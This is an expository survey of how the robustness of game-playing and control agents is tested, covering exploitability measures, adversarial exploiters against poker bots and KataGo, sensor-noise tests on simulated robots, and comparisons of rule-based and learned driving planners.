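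Whether the learner reaches its best payoff depends on the game. According to Mirani and McAvoy, Chen and Zinger proved that the learner always reaches it against strategies with a positive $\chi$ if $2P < S+T < 2R$ and each adjustment raises the learner's payoff. The standard payoffs satisfy this inequality. Mirani and McAvoy tested games that don't. Their learner starts with random probabilities of cooperating after each outcome and repeatedly makes a small adjustment in the direction that raises its payoff fastest.

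With $T=5$, $R=4$, $P=3$ and $S=0$, they ran 100 learners against each of 100 zero-determinant strategies. Against every strategy, some learners got stuck in mutual defection, about 15% on average. The reason is easiest to see when the fixed player keeps the two payoffs equal ($\chi=1$). The pair earns 6 points in a round of mutual defection, 8 in a round of mutual cooperation, and only 5 when their moves differ. If a learner that defects nearly all the time starts cooperating slightly more often, it mostly produces rounds in which the moves differ. Its payoff falls, so it returns to defecting and never reaches mutual cooperation.

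Mutual cooperation can itself be the poor outcome. With $T=7$, $R=2$, $P=0$ and $S=-1$, players do better when they often make opposite moves. Against one fixed strategy, 84% of 100,000 learners found the best payoff of 2.79, but 11% stopped at mutual cooperation, which paid 2.

Even with the standard payoffs, a learner can get stuck against a fixed opponent that isn't using a zero-determinant strategy. This happened against a minority of randomly chosen opponents, but Mirani and McAvoy show two against which the worst stopping point was the most common. They found that random noise in the learning or in the moves removed some of these failures, presumably because it moved learners out of poor positions.

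### When recovery comes too late

How a learner compares with a fixed agent depends on how long the test runs. With fences around the trees, a copy of the NovelGym planner frozen at the moment of the change would still succeed in 59% of attempts. The network succeeded in none at first and needed 701,760 steps to adapt, or about 1,750 attempts of 400 steps each. If it failed in all of those and then succeeded 92% of the time, its average success rate since the change would overtake the frozen planner's only after about 4,900 attempts. The network probably improved gradually, in which case it would overtake the planner sooner. Even so, a tester could easily prefer the frozen planner after 1,000 attempts and would prefer the network after 10,000.

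Learning can be slow even in very simple worlds. In *NovGrid* (2022), an agent had learned to open a door with one of two keys when the researchers switched which key worked. The agent took about 300,000 steps to adapt, and its reward then levelled off at 0.8, lower than before the switch.

An average over thousands of attempts also lets later successes offset early failures. But a physical robot may break on its first failure, and *NovelGym* notes that robots seldom get that much practice anyway. The relevant test for such a robot is therefore the one with learning switched off.

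## Searching for the opponent that does the most damage

An agent that has stopped learning can't repair a weakness, so an opponent that finds one can go on using it. A test against a pool of opponents may miss the weakness altogether. Let $u(y,x)$ be what opponent $y$ wins from agent $x$ on average, in a zero-sum game whose value is 0. If $P$ is the pool, then

$$\max_{y \in P} u(y,x) \le \max_{y} u(y,x).$$

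The left-hand side is the agent's worst result against any opponent in the pool. It is a lower bound on the right-hand side, which is the agent's exploitability. The two are equal only if some opponent in the pool does as much damage as a best reply.

The gap can be nearly as large as the game allows. For example, a program might play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and move at random unless the opponent's first 20 moves match a secret sequence. If they match, it plays rock for the rest of the match. An opponent who knows the sequence breaks even on average for 20 rounds, then wins 980 points by playing paper. All other opponents break even on average. There are about 3.5 billion possible openings of 20 moves, so if a tester ran 1,000 matches against each of 43 opponents that moved at random, the chance that any match would reveal the weakness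 is about 1 in 81,000.

### How to find a best reply

Once an agent's strategy is fixed, finding the best reply to it is a problem for one player, and in small games a computer can solve it exactly by working backwards from the end. Take tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Let $V_k(C)$ be the most an opponent can still earn with $k$ rounds left if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and $V_k(D)$ the most it can earn if tit-for-tat is about to defect. The opponent's move now determines tit-for-tat's move in the next round, so

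$$V_k(C) = \max\{3+V_{k-1}(C),\; 5+V_{k-1}(D)\},$$
$$V_k(D) = \max\{0+V_{k-1}(C),\; 1+V_{k-1}(D)\}.$$

With one round left the two values are 5 and 1, and with two rounds left they are 8 and 5. With $k$ rounds left the first value is $3k+2$, which confirms that the most an opponent can score in 200 rounds is 602 points, by defecting only in the last. The calculation takes a few hundred comparisons, although the opponent has $2^{200}$ possible sequences of moves.

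The amount of calculation grows quickly with the agent's memory. A rock-paper-scissors strategy that depends on the last ten rounds can face $9^{10}$ different histories, about 3.5 billion, and the calculation needs a value for each. Hidden information complicates it further. A poker player has to choose one action for all the hands the other player might hold, so the calculation must first weight each possible hand by its probability.

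When researchers can't calculate the most damaging opponent exactly, they freeze the agent and train a second agent, called an exploiter, solely to beat it. If the exploiter wins 80% of a large number of new games, the frozen agent loses that often to an opponent that follows the rules, however strange the exploiter's play or training was.

A failed search proves much less, because the exploiter may have had too little training, too short a memory or an unsuitable learning method. Against the program with the secret sequence, an exploiter gets no useful feedback until it happens to produce all 20 moves. In a million matches with random openings, it would have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of doing so even once. Someone who read the program's code would see the weakness immediately.

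### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors programs

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes a test built around a pool of hand-written programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran around 2000. Eighteen are "seed" programs, many deliberately weak, such as RockBot, which always plays rock. The other 25 are competitors' entries. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, predicts the opponent's next move in several ways. For each prediction, it generates replies at different depths of second-guessing, and it plays the reply from whichever approach has done best so far. Greenberg, which won the second, adds more predictors to the same design.

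Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, so scores run from −1,000 to 1,000. Lanctot and colleagues measure each agent's average return against the pool and its within-pool exploitability, which is the average amount it loses to the program that beats it most heavily. They subtract exploitability from average return to get an overall score.

| Agent | How it was made | Average return | Within-pool exploitability | Overall score |
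|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | By hand | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | By hand | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | Trained against the pool and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B | Language model with no training on the game | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Best regret minimiser | Learns during each match | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| RandBot | By hand; moves at random | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
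| Q-learner, sees ten rounds | Trained against another Q-learner | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| PiBot | By hand; plays the digits of pi | 4.5 | 81.0 | −76.5 |
| Q-learner, sees one round | Trained against another Q-learner | −531.3 | 994.5 | −1,525.8 |
| RockBot | By hand | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 |

(For the Q-learner that sees ten rounds, the paper prints an overall score of +8.1, but its own formula gives −9.1.)

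The learned agents cover nearly the whole range. The regret minimiser adjusts its moves so that, in hindsight, it would have gained little by following any one of a set of simple rules instead. PopRL scored highest among the learned agents but couldn't beat Greenberg or Iocaine Powder. It had also trained against all 43 programs used to score it, and a related experiment suggests that this helps considerably. An agent that trained against the whole pool averaged 220 points a match, while agents that trained against 33 of the programs averaged 120 to 130 against the ten left out.

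To check how much damage the pool failed to detect, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters against each program, using two learning methods and four lengths of memory, and kept the best result. The best exploiters won an average of 420.3 points, while the most damaging opponents in the pool won 316.1, or 75.2% as much. For most programs, this percentage was between 50% and 100%. Lanctot and colleagues therefore mainly used the pool, which needs far less computing.

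That is a reasonable shortcut for comparing agents, but 75.2% is a share of what eight exploiters found, which is only a lower bound on what an opponent could win. PiBot plays the same sequence in every match, so an opponent who knew the sequence would win all 1,000 rounds. The pool's best result against it was 81. Chinchilla guesses the opponent's next move and plays whatever beats the guess, with no randomness. Anyone who ran a copy of the model with the same prompt could predict every move and win 1,000 points, more than 20 times what any program in the pool won.

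A program's predictability can suggest other weaknesses that the pool missed. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each program's next move. Among the competitors' entries, its accuracy was highest for PeterBot, at 94%, and lowest for MarkovBails, at 48%. If wrong guesses lead equally often to ties and losses, a player who guesses a share $a$ of moves correctly earns an average of $(3a-1)/2$ points a round. Against PeterBot, that is 910 points a match, close to the 928 that the pool's best program won. Against MarkovBails, it is 220 points, while the pool's best program won only 18. The 220 points aren't a proven loss, because MarkovBails might play differently once it was losing, but it would be a good program to search for a stronger opponent against.

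Luck can also push a measured figure above the true exploitability. RandBot's true exploitability is 0, because nobody can gain on average against a random player, but its measured figure is 1.2. The score in one match against it has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so an average over 1,000 matches is typically off by 0.8, and the within-pool figure is the highest of 43 such averages. In the tests of learned agents, the same random strategy had a measured exploitability of 9.3, probably because each average included fewer matches. The Q-learner's 8.6 is therefore what one would expect from random play, and some of the difference between PopRL's 11.0 and Greenberg's 3.6 may be measurement error.

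### Poker programs that would have lost less by folding

Poker researchers had earlier found a large gap between tournament results and worst-case results. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has about $10^{14}$ decision points. Lisý and Bowling (below) credit much of the progress in that game to a method for measuring exploitability that Johanson and colleagues published in 2011. In the no-limit game, players can bet any number of chips, and the version that programs play in competition has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Until 2016, researchers could compare these programs only by having them play one another.

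Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a simple exploiter called local best response. It has access to the target's strategy, though not to its cards. It starts with equal probabilities for all the hands the target could hold, and after each of the target's actions it raises the probability of the hands that would have led to that action. It then chooses its own action as if nobody would bet again. The expected gain from a raise of $a$ chips is

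$$U(a) = f\cdot\text{pot} + (1-f)\left[w(\text{pot}+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\right],$$

where $f$ is the probability that the target folds, $w$ is the exploiter's chance of winning if it doesn't, and $c$ is the number of chips needed to match the last bet. The exploiter takes the action with the highest expected gain and folds if none is positive. Because it plays by the rules, its average winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

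The results are in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose 750.

| Program | Loss when the exploiter could only fold or call | Largest loss found |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the margin in each match between the top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Against the exploiter, they lost more than four times as much as they would have by folding every hand. All four programs used a strategy computed for a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. The exploiter could win heavily with those same bet sizes, so most of the losses evidently came from the grouping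 of hands. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four but had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

Lisý and Bowling also show how much a lower bound depends on the search. One program treated every hand separately but planned for only a few bet sizes. When the exploiter used the same few sizes, it lost 536 per hand, which would have made the program look unbeatable, although an exact best reply with those sizes wins only 90. With 56 sizes in the last two betting rounds, the exploiter won 2,403, far more than it would win against a player who always folds.

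Giving the exploiter more options sometimes reduced its winnings. With 56 bet sizes available from the start of the hand, it won 619 from Hyperborean 2013. When it could only check or call in the first two rounds, it won 5,062. The exploiter never looks more than one action ahead, so it bets heavily at the first favourable moment and misses larger gains later in the hand.

### Exact figures for learned agents

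Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, made it possible to compute the exploitability of learned agents exactly in five fairly large games. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. The fifth is a bluffing game with dice. The games have between 6 million and 27 million situations that players can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc, a tiny poker game that was an earlier favourite for exact tests. Their program takes less than two minutes and avoids storing the full table of payoffs.

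The measure is the average result of a best reply that plays each side half the time. At 0, no opponent can do better than break even, and at 1, the best reply wins every game. Rudolph and colleagues tested seven learning methods. For each method in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

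Four of the methods drew on techniques from game theory, mostly because researchers believed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in such games. None of the four did better than three general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step towards higher reward. One of the four, PSRO, repeatedly trains a best reply to a mixture of its earlier agents. An idealised version is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium eventually. But in the four board games, PSRO's median combination of settings had an exploitability between 0.99 and 1.00, so a best reply won practically every game. In two of these games, trained exploiters won about 0.14 and 0.20 points a game against agents produced by one of the policy gradient methods, though these figures are only lower bounds on the agents' exploitability.

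Settings made a large difference. Policy-gradient methods usually include a bonus for unpredictable play, and the least exploitable agents came from bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular software libraries set the bonus at 0.01 or lower by default, so anyone who used the defaults could easily have blamed the method itself. The random seed also mattered. In one version of Hex, several combinations of settings for PSRO reached an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others.

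Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that policy gradients are better in general. Four of the five games are similar, the study tested only one method from each older family, and exploitability was still falling when training stopped. But the study calculates the true worst case for each trained agent, which removes the doubt about whether the search for a damaging opponent was good enough.

### A superhuman Go program and its exploiters

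Nobody can compute a best reply in Go, so researchers have to train exploiters. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) targeted KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human.

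The exploiter trained against frozen copies of KataGo, moving from early versions to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. The first exploiter took advantage of how KataGo determines that a game is over, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. The researchers then added a rule to prevent this, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the amended program.

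The researchers trained another exploiter against the amended version of KataGo. That version was about as strong at normal Go as the original. The new exploiter led KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large group of stones. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at that level of search, so the added rule did not cause the weakness. When KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which can take over an hour, the exploiter still won 36 games out of 50. With so few games, the margin of error runs from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable against that much search.

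Wang and colleagues' exploiter beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, so it did not win by being better at Go. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against a second superhuman program and 3.5% against a third. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the exploiter's games and then used the same approach without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

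KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to the program's training in December 2022. By the following May, the old exploiter won none of 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions a move. Someone testing with only the old exploiter would have concluded that the problem was solved. But after more training, the exploiter won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now examined 4,096 positions a move.

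In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training the exploiter and retraining KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The table shows how newly trained exploiters did.

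| Target | Positions examined per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on positions from the attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four exploiters used variants of the same weakness. A fifth found a different one and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when that version examined 512 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the type of network isn't the cause. They suspect training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses.

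The results for the version that went through nine rounds show how misleading a failed search for an exploiter can be. One exploiter, trained without access to the earlier rounds, won 81% of games when the target examined 512 positions, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The exploiter's progress had levelled off, so a researcher could have concluded that examining a few thousand positions made this version safe. But the exploiter from the ninth round won 42% even when the target examined 16 times as many positions.

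The defences did increase the resources an attack needs, and an exploiter that stops working when its target searches 4,096 positions per move is less of a threat than one that keeps working. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they can't show whether later versions of KataGo have the same weakness. But the results show that passing a test against the previous exploiter is poor evidence that a network is free of the weakness.

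### Would anyone meet such an opponent?

Worst-case opponents may be unrealistic. The poker exploiter had access to the probability of every action its target might take with every hand, which no opponent at the table has. The Go exploiters could query their target's network during play, and they trained for hundreds or thousands of days of computer time. If an agent's opponents can only watch it play, the results from the rock-paper-scissors pool may be a better guide to its losses, since those programs had to work out each other's habits within a match. PiBot, for example, is safe from opponents that don't guess it uses pi.

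The Go evidence rebuts much of this objection. An exploiter needed special access to find the weakness, but a person could then use it without that access. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, so years of ordinary play had given no warning. Since the first report, other people have used the same approach to beat several other programs. When anyone can download an agent or query it freely, only one person has to do the search, and everybody else can copy the result.

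The poker results don't support such a strong reply. They show how much an opponent with full knowledge of a program could win, but not that anyone could learn enough from a realistic number of hands to win that much.

How seriously to take a worst case therefore depends on how hard it is to find and repeat. Tseng and colleagues define robustness partly in these terms, asking whether an agent makes losing mistakes that a human wouldn't, how much computing it takes to train a successful exploiter, and whether the agent can overcome the weakness by thinking for longer. The exploiter that won 81% of games after the nine rounds of defence needed less than 5% of its target's computing, so the target would fail the second test as well as the first.

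### Unexploitable and mediocre

Low exploitability only limits an agent's losses. RandBot is the least exploitable program in the rock-paper-scissors pool, but it only breaks even on average against RockBot, which a player who always chose paper would beat 1,000 to nothing. Greenberg wins 288 points a match against the same pool by predicting its opponents. To do this, it has to depart from random play, which may let a better predictor exploit it.

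Lanctot and colleagues weight the two figures equally in their overall score, and the ranking depends on this choice. RandBot ranks 17th out of 43, although it earns nothing on average against the pool. PredBot earns an average of 167 points a match but ranks 22nd because it loses 268 points to one opponent. PredBot is the better choice if every opponent in the pool is equally likely, and RandBot is better if the only opponent is the one that beats PredBot most heavily. A high score also doesn't imply low exploitability. The random poker player, for example, did well because its opponents folded too often.

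The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no single value from which to measure a shortfall, so researchers often ask instead whether a population using a strategy can keep out newcomers. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) argue that no strategy can do so indefinitely, because for every equilibrium there is a sequence of newcomers that would undo it, even if no single newcomer could.

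Tit-for-tat illustrates the problem. Suppose matches last 200 rounds on average and nobody knows when they will end. In a population of tit-for-tat players, everyone earns about 600 points a match, and a lone player who always defects earns only 204. But a player who always cooperates also earns 600, so nothing stops such players from becoming more common by chance. If they make up a share $q$ of the population, a defector who turns up earns 1,000 points from each of them and 204 from each tit-for-tat player. It does better than everyone else once

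$$1000q + 204(1-q) > 600,$$

which is true when $q$ exceeds about 0.50. Harmless cooperators can therefore open the way for defectors.

A population of defectors isn't safe either. A player who defects first and then copies the opponent behaves exactly like the defectors there, so these copiers can also become more common by chance. If tit-for-tat then arrives, it earns 199 points against a defector, one less than defectors earn from each other, but about 500 against a copier, because the two take turns exploiting each other. Tit-for-tat outscores the defectors once roughly one player in 300 is a copier.

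In a zero-sum game, an agent's exploitability can reach zero, and then no opponent can exploit it. If García and van Veelen are right, the repeated prisoner's dilemma offers no such guarantee, so anyone who claims that a strategy is robust in that game has to specify which newcomers it can keep out and in what order they arrive.

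## Hand-designed and learned agents under the same perturbation

A few studies put hand-designed and learned agents through the same test. This makes their scores easier to compare than scores from separate tests, but the agents usually differ in more than whether they were designed or learned. One may read sensors that the other ignores, have thousands more adjustable parameters, or have practised against the opponents it meets in the test. Any of these differences can make one agent look more robust, regardless of how its rule was chosen.

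### Robots that walk without sensing

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared four learning methods with a much simpler controller on five simulated robots. The simple controller swings each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm. The target position of joint $i$ at time $t$ is

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i,$$

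where $a_i$ sets the size of the swing, $b_i$ its centre and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative. Nothing in the formula depends on what the robot senses, so a computer could calculate every target before the robot moves.

These oscillators are only partly hand-designed. People chose the formula and the range of values to try for each robot, but a search algorithm then tuned the values to maximize reward. The swimming robot needed three tuned values. On average, the oscillators had 800 times fewer parameters than the networks trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and 27,000 times fewer than those trained with SAC, the strongest method in the study.

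Raffin and colleagues trained the learning methods for a million time steps and repeated every experiment with ten seeds. The table shows the average scores without perturbation.

| Robot | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
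| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 |

The paper reports the same PPO average and standard error for Hopper and Walker, so one entry is probably a copying mistake. Tripling the search budget raised the oscillators' scores by at least about two thirds on every robot except Swimmer, where they had little room to improve.

The researchers then disturbed one sensor by adding random noise to its reading, replacing the reading with zero, or replacing it with a constant 5. SAC's performance fell quickly in all three cases. PPO and ARS also got worse, but less than the other learning methods, while the oscillators' scores didn't change. In a further test, pushing the robot at random about 50 times per episode did lower the oscillators' scores.

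The oscillators' immunity to sensor faults follows from their formula, so the experiment could hardly have come out differently. The immunity also covers only faults in the controller's input. A separate routine, which Raffin and colleagues count as part of the environment, turns each target position into a motor force by comparing it with the joint's actual position and speed. In their example code, this routine reads the joint's true position straight from the simulator, so noise added to the controller's input doesn't affect the reading. On a real robot, a faulty joint sensor would affect the oscillators too.

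SAC also started so far ahead on HalfCheetah that it could lose three quarters of its score there and still beat the oscillators.

When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on the sensor that they later disturbed, it kept much more of its performance than ordinary SAC did. They conclude that it had learned to ignore that sensor, which wasn't needed for these tasks. Ordinary SAC had come to depend on the sensor.

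### How much to trust a sensor

A small calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose pushes move a robot off course by a random amount $x$ with average zero and variance $\sigma_x^2$. Its sensor reports $x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with average zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If the controller corrects a fraction $k$ of the reported error, the robot is left off course by $(1-k)x - k\varepsilon$, and the average squared error is

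$$E = (1-k)^2\sigma_x^2 + k^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

A controller that ignores the sensor has $k=0$. Training without noise gives $k=1$, because correcting the whole reported error is best when the report is exact. Training with noise gives $k = \sigma_x^2/(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$, which is 0.2 when the noise has four times the variance of the pushes. The table gives the average squared error, with the variance of ordinary pushes set to 1.

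| Controller | Ordinary pushes, exact sensor | Ordinary pushes, noisy sensor | Pushes three times as strong, exact sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the sensor ($k=0$) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Trained without noise ($k=1$) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Trained with noise ($k=0.2$) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 5.76 |

The controller that ignores its sensor would do better than the one trained without noise if the test only added noise, but worse if the test only strengthened the pushes. The results would be the same if an engineer had picked each value of $k$ by hand.

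In this example, training with noise makes the controller perform worse when the sensor is exact, because it corrects less. SAC probably lost very little performance this way, since it didn't need any information from the disturbed sensor.

### From the simulator to a real robot

Raffin and colleagues also tested SAC and the oscillators on a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. They trained both controllers in a simulator that modelled the springs but not motor behaviour, then ran them on the real robot without further training. The reward was the distance covered.

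| Controller | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 | 65% |

SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but barely moved the real robot. Nothing in its reward discouraged these commands, which Raffin and colleagues warn can also damage the motors. A slow sine wave can't produce them, so choosing that formula ruled out this failure in advance.

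The researchers deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulator's physics during training or penalising jerky movement, so their result applies to SAC without them. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning has handled much harder terrain elsewhere. The speeds are averages over ten test episodes, apparently with one trained controller of each kind, so another SAC run might have transferred better or worse.

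Raffin and colleagues favour combining a built-in rhythm with learned corrections. They don't propose replacing learned controllers with oscillators, which can't recover from a fall.

### Trained strategies among their training partners

Learned strategies have done better than hand-written ones in some large prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Harper and colleagues ran two tournaments of 176 strategies, one with 200-round matches and one in which noise flipped each move with 5% probability, and repeated each 50,000 times. Without noise, learned strategies took the first 11 places. With noise, the hand-written strategy DBS came first, and learned strategies took eight of the next 14 places.

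| Strategy | Origin | Points per round, no noise | Points per round, 5% noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | By hand, for noise | 2.857 | 2.573 | 0.284 |
| Five-node network | Trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 | 0.330 |
| 16-state machine | Trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 | 0.404 |
| Omega Tit For Tat | By hand, for noise | 2.841 | 2.387 | 0.454 |
| Five-node network | Trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 | 0.502 |
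| 16-state machine | Trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 | 0.577 |
| Fool Me Once | By hand, not for noise | 2.844 | at most 2.34 | at least 0.50 |
| Lookup table | Trained without noise | 2.955 | at most 2.34 | at least 0.61 |

All four strategies that were designed or trained to handle noise lost less than the four that were not. Fool Me Once, one of the latter, defects for the rest of the match after its opponent's second defection, and with 5% errors even a friendly opponent soon defects twice by accident.

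Training with noise lowered the network's score by about 0.05 points a round in the error-free tournament and raised it by 0.12 in the noisy one. The 16-state machine's score fell by 0.03 and rose by 0.14, respectively.

How well a strategy handles noise also depends on the information it uses. The lookup table won without noise but fell out of the top 15 with it. Apart from the opponent's two opening moves, it uses only the last two rounds, and Harper and colleagues suggest that this makes it hard to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate probes and retaliation. The network also receives the total number of cooperations and defections so far, which a single flipped move hardly changes.

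These tournaments provide little evidence of how trained strategies would do against unfamiliar opponents. Most of the trained entries had practised against an earlier version of the same library, which lacked DBS and several other opponents, so their scores are closer to results on training levels than on held-out ones. Few of the people who wrote the other strategies can have had a similar chance to adjust them to the opponents in these tournaments.

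Holding back opponents at random would not fully solve the problem, because the library contains families of near-copies. For example, ten of the 176 entries are versions of a rule that follows the majority of the opponent's moves, and five more play at random and differ only in how often they cooperate. A random split would usually leave strategies much like the held-out ones among the training opponents, so a researcher would have to hold back whole families.

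### Rule-based planners in simulated traffic

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that hand-written rules for self-driving cars do generalise, contrary to a common argument for learned planners. They tested planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A planner controls one car for 15 seconds and earns up to 100 points for things like progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance. It usually scores zero if it is at fault in a collision.

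The surrounding cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to traffic by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the car in front and $s^*$ the safety margin. The constant $a$ limits acceleration, and $\delta$ controls how it tapers off near the target speed. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$, and it slows down when the gap shrinks to $s^*$.

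Dauner and colleagues built a planner called PDM-Closed on the same rule. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane (the centre and a metre to either side). It simulates four seconds of each path, assuming everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and chooses the path with the best score. The table shows results on 1,118 scenarios.

| Planner | Origin | Score in recorded traffic | Score in IDM traffic |
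|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 53 | 50 |
| Replay of the human driver | Recording | 94 | 80 |

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the nuPlan benchmark, warns that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage when the surrounding cars follow a similar rule. PDM-Closed scored just as well among cars that repeated recorded movements, so such an advantage can't explain most of its lead.

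PDM-Closed's other advantages had more to do with what each planner was designed to do. It ranks its candidate paths with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own scoring. The learned planners were trained to predict where a human driver would go, and small errors in such predictions can accumulate until the car leaves the road. An especially simple learned planner predicted the human's path best of all, scoring 86 out of 100, but scored only 54 when it had to drive in IDM traffic.

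A learned planner can do much better if its training resembles the test. *CaRL* (2025) trained a planner by reinforcement learning, which rewards driving well instead of copying a person. On the same scenarios, the planner scored 91.3 in recorded traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic, within about two points of PDM-Closed. Most of the gap that Dauner and colleagues found therefore seems to come from how the planners were trained rather than from learning itself.

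### Unusual roads and different neighbours

Dauner and colleagues note that they didn't test unfamiliar towns or new types of scenario, and that PDM-Closed never changes lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a set of 80 altered nuPlan scenarios, to test planners in unusual situations without retraining. There are ten scenarios of each of eight types:

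- passing a construction zone
- passing an accident
- reacting to a pedestrian who steps into the road
- edging around a parked vehicle
- overtaking a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane
- changing lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic (three types)

PDM-Closed can move at most a metre from the centre of its lane, so its rules exclude some of these manoeuvres. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that can change lanes and relax its rules where necessary. This planner scored nearly twice as high on interPlan as the best earlier rule-based planner. Better rules removed much of the earlier planners' weakness, so that weakness was evidently in the particular rules people had written. The new planner scored 74 when combined with a learned planner that uses a language model.

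*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) builds a harder variant of interPlan by applying eight templates to each of ten base scenarios. The resulting 80 scenarios can provide less evidence than 80 independent ones would. A planner that has trouble with one base scenario, perhaps because of an awkward junction, could fail all eight versions of it for the same reason.

Changing the surrounding drivers also affects the ranking. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced IDM with a model trained on recorded traffic. The model controls the cars most likely to interact with the planner's car, and the others repeat their recorded movements. The table gives scores on a random and a hard selection of scenarios.

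| Planner | Random: IDM traffic | Random: learned traffic | Hard: IDM traffic | Hard: learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

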